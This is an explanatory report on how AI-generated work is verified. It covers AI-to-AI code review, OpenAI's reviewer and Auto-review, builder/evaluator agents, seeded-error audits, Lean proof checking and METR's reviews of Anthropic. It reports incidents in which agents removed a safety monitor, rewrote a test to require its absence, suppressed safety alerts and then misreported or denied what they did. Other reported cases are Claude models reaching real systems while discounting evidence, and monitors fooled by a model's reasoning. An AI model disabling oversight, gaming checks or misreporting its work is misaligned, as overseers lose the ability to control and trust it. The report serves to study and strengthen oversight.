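Coding agents often leave a signature on their pull requests, such as a line naming the tool. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, used these signatures to identify 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in public projects between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 of them (8.8%) received a review from an AI tool. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, a different product reviewed it in 45,269, and 4,773 pull requests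 received both kinds of review. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

Of the pull requests written and reviewed by the same product, GitHub Copilot wrote 80%. Claude Code reviewed only 10 of the 2,052 AI-reviewed pull requests it had written. The choice of reviewer may therefore depend more on how each product is set up than on any judgment about reviewer independence. How often a model reviewed its own work is also unknown, because one product can run several models and two products can use the same one.

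In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's study, Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Two other reviewers showed a similar gap, while OpenAI's Codex commented about equally on both. Lenient reviewers might be expected to comment less on their own product's code, but these results are weak evidence against leniency. The pull requests differed in size, language and project, and most of the gap came from a minority of them that received very many comments. The researchers also had no record of which pull requests contained bugs, so the extra comments could reflect stricter review, worse code or more false alarms.

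The study also could not show whether a person had reviewed the same code, and it had no matched set of human-written pull requests for comparison. It is therefore good evidence that AI-to-AI review is common, but not that it works.

There is less evidence about other kinds of work. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had based a major decision on AI output that proved wrong or misleading. Some used one AI to check another. The percentages indicate how much AI output businesses have to check, but they don't measure how many businesses use a second AI to do it or how well that works. The 56% also excludes leaders who never found out that an insight they relied on was wrong. GWI sells research data, so it has a commercial interest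 in people doubting AI-generated insights.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer built from the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with additional training for reviewing. It is therefore checking its own work when it reviews code that Codex wrote. OpenAI ran the reviewer on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

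OpenAI's code reviewer can read the whole project and run code, whereas earlier reviewers typically saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these abilities, and specialised training improved the results further.

The reviewer is supposed to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

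value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment would save 60 minutes of later repairs if correct, takes 5 minutes to check, and wastes another 10 if wrong. It is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment about a typo that would save only two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes longer than that.

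OpenAI favoured precision over recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing. When they use automated checks to train a model to write code, they make the opposite choice and accept some oversensitivity so that the checks catch as many mistakes as possible.

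However, the formula doesn't always favour precision. If the bug in the example would take up 100 hours instead of one, a comment would be worth making at a probability of just 0.25%. A bank that used a reviewer tuned for ordinary software might therefore miss warnings it would have wanted. Developers can change the balance with written instructions to the reviewer, but they have to know to do so.

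### What the edit rate measures

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's code, but acknowledge having no clean, direct measurement.

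The edit rate is closer to a measure of precision than of false acceptance. A lenient reviewer would not comment on some bugs, but this wouldn't lower the edit rate, and could even raise it if the reviewer mentioned only the most obvious bugs. Comparing how often the reviewer commented would be more informative, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for human-written code to compare with the 36%.

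Suppose Codex writes 1,000 pull requests and the reviewer makes one comment on each of 360. If 46% of the comments lead to an edit, about 166 pull requests change. Suppose, generously, that every edit fixes a bug and leaves no other bug in that pull request. The reviewer then missed 17% of the faulty pull requests if 200 of the 1,000 originally contained a bug, and 72% if 600 did. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

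Edits are also an imperfect sign that a comment was right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct warning. Authors often use Codex to make the changes, so the same model may write the code, criticise it and repair it.

In a more controlled test, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation an AI reviewer could use and counted how many known bugs it found in OpenAI's code. An earlier AI reviewer had found the bugs, and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But as the researchers reduced the computation, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by humans.

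A company that saves money on checking may therefore lose the most protection on AI-written code. Shared error could explain the difference, but the two sets of code contained different bugs, and those in Codex's code may have been subtler. The test also leaves out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, so it probably overstates recall. It also could not count any new bugs the reviewer found when given more time. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem, though planted errors may not resemble those in real work.

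OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of users' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and that fewer merged pull requests seemed to need later bug fixes. The first figure covers only people who chose to react, and mostly reflects whether they found the comments useful. The drop in bug fixes could be due to improvements in the model that wrote the code, since OpenAI didn't compare similar projects with and without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, a form of automation bias.

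### Approving an agent's actions

OpenAI's Auto-review judges an agent's actions instead of finished code. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It previously had to ask the user for permission to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a separate agent can decide instead, based on what the user wants, the security rules and the action's likely effects.

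OpenAI separated the reviewing agent from the main agent because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle. But the reviewing agent ran on GPT-5.4, so the two agents could be running the same model or closely related ones.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

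OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right, the false rejection rate was 0.9%. The approval rate alone can't show whether Auto-review was rubber-stamping requests, but OpenAI also tested it on constructed examples of overreaching actions, such as transferring data or weakening security settings when the user hadn't intended it. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these, so it was not just rubber-stamping, and its false acceptance rate was 9.7%.

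Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are overreaching. At these rates, Auto-review would deny 9 of them, along with about 90 harmless requests, and approve one. Overreaching actions would fall from one in 1,000 requests to about one in 10,000 approvals. This tenfold reduction assumes that real overreaching actions are as easy to recognise as the synthetic ones. OpenAI used synthetic examples because dangerous actions are rare in its own records, and that rarity also makes it hard to check whether the examples are realistic.

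OpenAI also does not report how many of the synthetic actions a person would have denied. Users are an imperfect standard, since some approve commands they don't understand and others write permission rules so broad that few requests reach them. Auto-review might be stricter than a tired user but less reliable than a careful one. Finding out would require testing people and Auto-review on the same requests.

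Trębacz and colleagues write that the system "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In their tests, it sometimes approved commands that it should have referred to a person. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Separating the builder from the evaluator

A product team can also use a second agent to improve work before anyone sees it. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of having Claude build complete applications over several hours. When agents evaluated their own work, they confidently praised it even when its quality was obviously mediocre to a person. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can establish that a page looks good. The engineer therefore used separate Claude agents for building and evaluating:

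1. A planning agent expands a short request into a full description of the application.
2. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree on what counts as finished and how to test it. One stage had 27 criteria.
3. The builder writes the code and checks it before handing it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, reports bugs and scores the work on several criteria. If any score is below its minimum, the stage fails and the builder gets detailed feedback.

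Separating the evaluator from the builder was not enough to make it strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. Shared error can't explain this, because the evaluator had detected the faults, and neither can self-attribution bias in its simplest form, because another agent had done the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Tuning the evaluator this way was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work, though the evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the application it hadn't tested thoroughly.

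The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, although it cost more than 20 times as much to make. The full system also had a planner, a longer list of features and far more computing time, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. A fairer test would remove only the evaluator, let the builder spend the money saved and run each version several times.

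The evaluator's reports provide more direct evidence. In a later test, with evaluation moved to the end of the build, Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program but left central features unfinished. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording sound.

With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for some tasks that the previous model had not handled reliably alone. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably. This rule makes sense for an experimental music program, but it is harder to apply to high-stakes work, where the harm from one rare error may outweigh the cost of thousands of checks. A team also can't know that a model is reliable at a task until someone has checked a good deal of its work.

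### An agent's false denial

Incidents are less useful for estimating how often checks fail, but they can show in detail how a failure happened. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had removed a safety monitor while moving a program to match an existing example. OpenAI wrote that the agent afterwards "falsely claimed" it had not.

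Zorz (2026) explains in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent had first reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor, and made the false claim only when the user asked directly. It had also replaced a test requiring the monitor with one requiring its absence. A passing test would also have given the user false reassurance, because a test that the agent can rewrite is not an independent check.

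In the other case OpenAI disclosed, a researcher told an agent not to post messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent treated this instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. Like the write-ups from the Epoch AI experiment, its report left out important information.

Nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. Auto-review either approved the actions or never reviewed them. OpenAI has since given it specific instructions about monitoring. The company could not have learned from the 90.3% result on synthetic examples that Auto-review needed those instructions.

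OpenAI suggests the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it.

### Discounted evidence

An agent may also misjudge its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that favoured continuing the task.

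Anthropic showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. These instances were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model therefore had at least some of the knowledge it needed, but had not applied it during the task. The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation interfered, because the fresh context removed both the model's previous reasoning and the false statement that the test was a simulation.

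Questioning the model afterwards didn't give reliable answers either. Mythos 5 was inconsistent about whether its actions could have caused harm, and it admitted the possibility more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. But an internal research model involved in another incident acknowledged its biased reasoning when asked.

The model's reasoning could also mislead a separate verifier. Anthropic found that newly built monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. These monitors did catch the other incidents Anthropic tested. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A separate monitor gives less protection when it relies on the generator's account of the facts.

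Anthropic's staff relied too heavily on the models' own account. In July, the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models had repeatedly referred to a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It made this correction after a longer investigation that included rerunning the model with altered evidence and examining its activations.

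### Incidents that nobody noticed

Published incidents are only the ones that someone found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) but left out a set from runs in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth incident, from January.

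Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents was a useful but small test. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence, the search could be missing up to about 53% of them. This calculation assumes that the known incidents are typical, but they may be easier to find than those that haven't come to light. Claude was also reviewing records of Claude models, so it could have missed an incident because of an error it shares with them.

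The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts may disclose more failures than one with worse models and no search, so incident counts are a poor way to compare companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems they describe, and they choose what to measure and publish. Their admissions of failure are fairly credible because such admissions are embarrassing, but readers can't tell from them how many similar failures remain undiscovered. Favourable figures need more caution, especially when outsiders can't inspect the underlying records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

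## How to build in an independent check and audit it

METR can investigate Anthropic's incidents independently because it is a separate organisation that reads the transcripts for itself. A company can build some of that separation into a check that runs on every code change, clinical draft or agent action.

### What a verifier can be independent in

| Independent in | What it means | What can happen without it |
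|---|---|---|
| Context | The verifier does not see the conversation that produced the work | It judges the work leniently or adopts the generator's reasoning |
| Model | The verifier has different training, or is a program or a person | It repeats the generator's mistake |
| Evidence | The verifier reads the source records or runs the test itself | It believes a false report |
| Incentive | The verifier gains nothing by approving | It treats approval as a step towards finishing the task |
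| Authority | The verifier can stop the work, and the generator cannot change the check | The generator rewrites the test or ignores the verdict |

A check can be independent in some ways but not others. The monitors that missed the Mythos 5 incident were separate from the agent, but they lacked independent evidence and accepted the agent's claim that the environment was simulated.

Song proposes a slightly different list, which also includes time and structure. A reviewer is independent in time if it makes a single pass with no memory of earlier rounds, and in structure if it does not rank below the generator. In Song's earlier work, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and confirmed them. Song does not rely on these results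 in the newer paper, so they are only weak evidence that extra agents add little if each one reads the previous agent's verdict.

Song also tried hiding the original request from the reviewer. F1 rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker outside reviewers and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these changes were significant. Hiding the request seems a poor idea in high-stakes work, because a reviewer that never saw a requirement can't notice that it is missing from the output. It makes more sense to hide the generator's explanation and give the reviewer the request and the source records.

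Software engineers drew similar distinctions long before language models existed. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the verifiers did not develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and can report the results without pressure from the developers. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the verifiers' budget. Using another company's model as the reviewer provides only part of technical independence. If the team that wants to ship the product also pays for each review, it can weaken the check by running any reviewing model at a lower effort setting.

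Banks have a comparable practice for the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Expertise matters because an independent reviewer who misses most errors is little use. The guidance also asks banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same assumptions or data, which is how models come to share errors.

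The guidance sets no enforceable standards, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to draft credit reports must therefore decide for itself how far to apply these principles.

### Checks that need no model's judgement

A program can check work by running code or comparing two records, without relying on a model's judgment. For code, the simplest such check is a set of tests that someone else writes from the specification and stores where the agent can't edit them. When the agent finishes, a separate service copies the change into a clean environment and runs the tests there. A test for a bug fix should also fail on the old code, since a test that passes both before and after the fix can't show that the bug is gone.

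A program can compare every dose in a discharge summary with the prescribing system, or every file that an agent claims to have read with the log of files it opened. The agent must not be able to write to those records. The program also needs a "not checked" result for cases such as the prescribing system being offline, and that result must not count as a pass.

Mathematics has the strictest independent checks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer usually has to do the checking because there are so many steps.

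### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and nobody could verify that much by reading it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certification rests on four findings:

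1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, which contains the proof in raw form.
3. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in that file was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers by different authors, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The exported file is inert data, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with the checkers.

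Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies, since an altered definition could have changed what the theorem meant. Two older checker versions did not support part of the proof, and Sutherland recorded that they gave no verdict instead of counting a pass or a failure.

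Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped write. This matters little, because separate programs determined the results and Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone can repeat the checks. A model can safely operate a check if it can't influence the result and other people can reproduce the check.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the hope behind this, which is that a bug in one checker will not be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely on that hope. Relying on it also became less comfortable in 2026, when AI models got much better at finding bugs and several turned up in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof, and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit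 such a bug unless asked to. Breitner's checker, con-leche, and another called con-ron come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, so confidence in the result doesn't depend only on the checkers having different bugs.

### What people still have to confirm

None of these programs can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mathlib's version, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, covers every complex number s:

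if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what happens when a clause is missing. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. An early version also lacked the exception for s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean assigns one anyway, as it does for every function everywhere. Two mathematicians who read that version pointed out the problem. If Lean's arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false, but the value is about −0.977, so adding the exception made no difference.

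*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis well before the proof existed, so nobody could have chosen an easier statement to suit the proof.

That safeguard is often missing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such proofs, discusses 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Someone who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily think that Lean had checked the main result. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. For a theorem that classifies certain finite groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

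People who rely on software tests also have to decide whether the behavior being tested is what they want. A test can confirm that a shop's code gives no discount on exactly 100 items, but someone at the shop has to say whether that is the rule the shop wanted.

### A code change

A review protocol in the UT Austin slides leaves the builder in charge of the code but not of the verdict:

1. Software records the complete change, so that everyone knows which version the reviewer saw.
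2. Another developer's model reads the recorded change in a fresh context. It can read the rest of the project but can't write to it.
3. The reviewer gives the location of each problem, says what would resolve it and rates it as a blocker, an improvement or a minor point.
4. The builder answers each finding exactly once, by fixing the problem, disputing it with evidence, investigating it or, for minor points, acknowledging it.
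5. The reviewer checks those answers in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, any remaining blocker goes to a person.

The builder and reviewer models settle disagreements with evidence. For example, if the reviewer objects that no test covers two companies that both have a user numbered 7, the builder can point to a test that covers this case and fails on the old code. If the models still disagree after the last round, the change doesn't pass by default.

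The protected tests should run first, because they take little compute, and a failure should block the change even if the reviewing model approves it. If the builder disputes a test, the engineer responsible for the specification decides whether the test is wrong.

Shen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much engineer time this check would take, since their reviewers also worked on patches that had passed earlier tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of right ones. If 1,000 changes pass the tests and 100 of them are wrong, a reviewer with those rates would object to 55 wrong changes and 54 right ones. At 15 minutes per objection, an engineer would need about 27 hours to settle them all, and 45 wrong changes would still get through. For code that handles payments or controls access, an engineer should therefore read every change,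 including those the reviewer accepted.

### A clinical draft

For a discharge summary, the main verifier should be a clinician who knows the patient. Before reading the draft, the clinician lists the few facts it must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a pending test result. Seeing the draft first could bias the clinician's judgement towards it.

A program then compares the drugs, doses, allergies and dates in the draft with the hospital's records. A model from another developer compares the remaining statements with the source notes, much as VeriFact did, and checks whether the draft includes the facts the clinician listed. The clinician sees each objection beside the relevant passage of the notes. The software shows no overall "passed" mark, because one might encourage the clinician to read less carefully.

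If a dose doesn't match the prescription, the summary can't go out until a clinician has corrected whichever is wrong. The clinician can overrule the model, since the patient may have said something nobody wrote down, but then adds the missing information to the record. If two notes contradict each other, the doctor responsible for the patient decides which is right.

In the simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that rate, editing 20 summaries a day would take 90 minutes. VeriFact's verdicts differed from the clinicians' consensus on 7.3% of sentences in AI-written summaries. In a 40-sentence summary, that would mean about three wrong verdicts, some false alarms and some missed errors. The checks could easily take up all the time the draft saves. The parts of this design also come from separate experiments, so a hospital would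 have to test them together before relying on them.

### An irreversible agent action

Nobody can take back a confidential email once the recipient has read it, so the check has to come before the action. The agent should not hold the password or key needed to act. Instead, it sends a request to a separate service:

1. A program works out what the action would do, for example which file would go to which address, or how many rows a command would delete.
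2. The program applies fixed rules, such as a ban on sending confidential files outside the company.
3. A model in a fresh context compares the action with the user's original request. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which could persuade it that the action is harmless.
4. The person responsible for the data or money approves that exact action. If the agent then changes the file or the recipient, the approval no longer counts.

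Any check can stop the action. The responsible person can overrule the model but not a fixed rule, and changing a rule requires a second person. If nobody answers, the action does not go ahead. That default is safe for a payment but might be dangerous for software that controls a leaking pipe, so the designers have to choose the default for each system in advance.

Delaying an action can take less work than getting another opinion on it. If the company holds outgoing mail for ten minutes and keeps deleted rows for a month, it can reverse some actions that would otherwise be final, so fewer requests need a person's review.

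In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox. A person would need 24 hours to review them at two minutes each, and few people would still be reading closely by the end. If only 20 were irreversible, reviewing just those would take 40 minutes. Auto-review, with its false rejection rate of 0.9%, would wrongly block about six of the 720.

### Auditing the check with seeded errors

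The bank guidance separates validation from internal audit, which judges whether the validation is rigorous and generally doesn't repeat it. An auditor can judge an AI check without repeating it by taking work that experts have confirmed is right, adding an error to some items and sending them all through the usual process. Software then removes the test items so that nobody uses them.

The share of seeded errors that the verifier approves estimates its false acceptance rate, and the share of unaltered items that it rejects estimates its false rejection rate. Without the unaltered items, a verifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

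A perfect score on a small sample proves little. If a verifier misses a share m of errors, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded errors | Upper bound if none missed | Upper bound if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

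A verifier that catches all 30 seeded errors could still miss 9.5% of errors. To show that it misses no more than 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. If a hospital produces 10,000 drafts a year and 500 contain a serious error, a verifier with a 9.5% miss rate would let about 48 through, compared with 5 at 1%. The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable makes the upper bound on the miss rate too low.

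The bound applies to the whole mix of errors, not to each type. Song planted five types of error, including factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functions. If an auditor divides 30 errors equally among five types, the verifier could catch all six of one type and still miss up to 39% of errors of that type in deployment. A hospital that worries most about wrong doses should plant more dosing errors and report the results for them separately.

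### Using the generator's own errors

People tend to plant mistakes they can think of, so a verifier could catch all 299 planted errors and still approve the errors it shares with the generator. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Suppose a verifier misses 1% of planted errors but 40% of the generator's own. An audit that used only planted errors would measure a 1% miss rate, but the rate in deployment would be 40%, because every error there comes from the generator. The sample must therefore include mistakes the generator has made.

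The audit must also present those mistakes in the format used in deployment, because self-attribution bias depends on where the work appears. If the deployed model checks its work in a later turn, the auditor should put the faulty work in the model's earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues could put prepared text there, but they couldn't insert it into a reasoning model's current reply, partly because the developers' interfaces don't allow it. To audit a check in the same reply, the auditor has to let the model do new work and then identify the model's errors.

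Records of past errors are a biased sample because they include only the errors somebody noticed. Having experts examine a random sample of approved work reduces this bias. Two experts working separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the errors that the first found, so if that rate holds for all errors, the total is about 60. The two experts found 50 between them, which leaves about 10. If they tend to overlook the same subtle errors, more than 10 remain.

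Test items should also look like ordinary work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and might behave differently in use.

A model update requires a new audit because a new generator makes different errors and a new verifier may miss different ones. The auditor can reuse planted errors if nobody has used them to tune the verifier, but has to collect the generator's own errors again. The logs must record which version of a model answered. Song recorded only the version the software requested, so nobody can confirm which one the provider ran.

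Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. After an update, a hospital or software team could similarly send more work to people until the new audit is finished.

### Rules on oversight and monitoring

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the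 necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Many coding and note-writing tools may fall outside the high-risk class. The Act also sets no maximum miss rate for human overseers, so a company could appoint a reviewer without knowing how many errors that reviewer catches.

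In the United States, Rao and colleagues wrote a report for NIST, the national standards agency, that describes problems but sets no rules. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they divide monitoring of deployed AI into six categories: whether the system works as intended, runs reliably, suits its users, resists attack, follows the law and benefits society. They conclude that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. NIST (2026) lists several open questions, including how often to monitor, how monitoring relates to auditing and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Anyone planning an audit with seeded errors has to answer these three questions without official guidance.

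### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside auditor can check a company's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims nobody intended. The report also includes Claude's review of that assessment, which is close to self-verification.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reason the risk is low matters because limited capabilities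 will stop being a protection as models improve.

The reviewers worked for a separate organisation but depended on Anthropic for their evidence and saw only its internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

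Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also listed requirements for evaluators, including expertise and no equity in the company they evaluate. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had this kind of access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

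Readers of the published results saw less evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.
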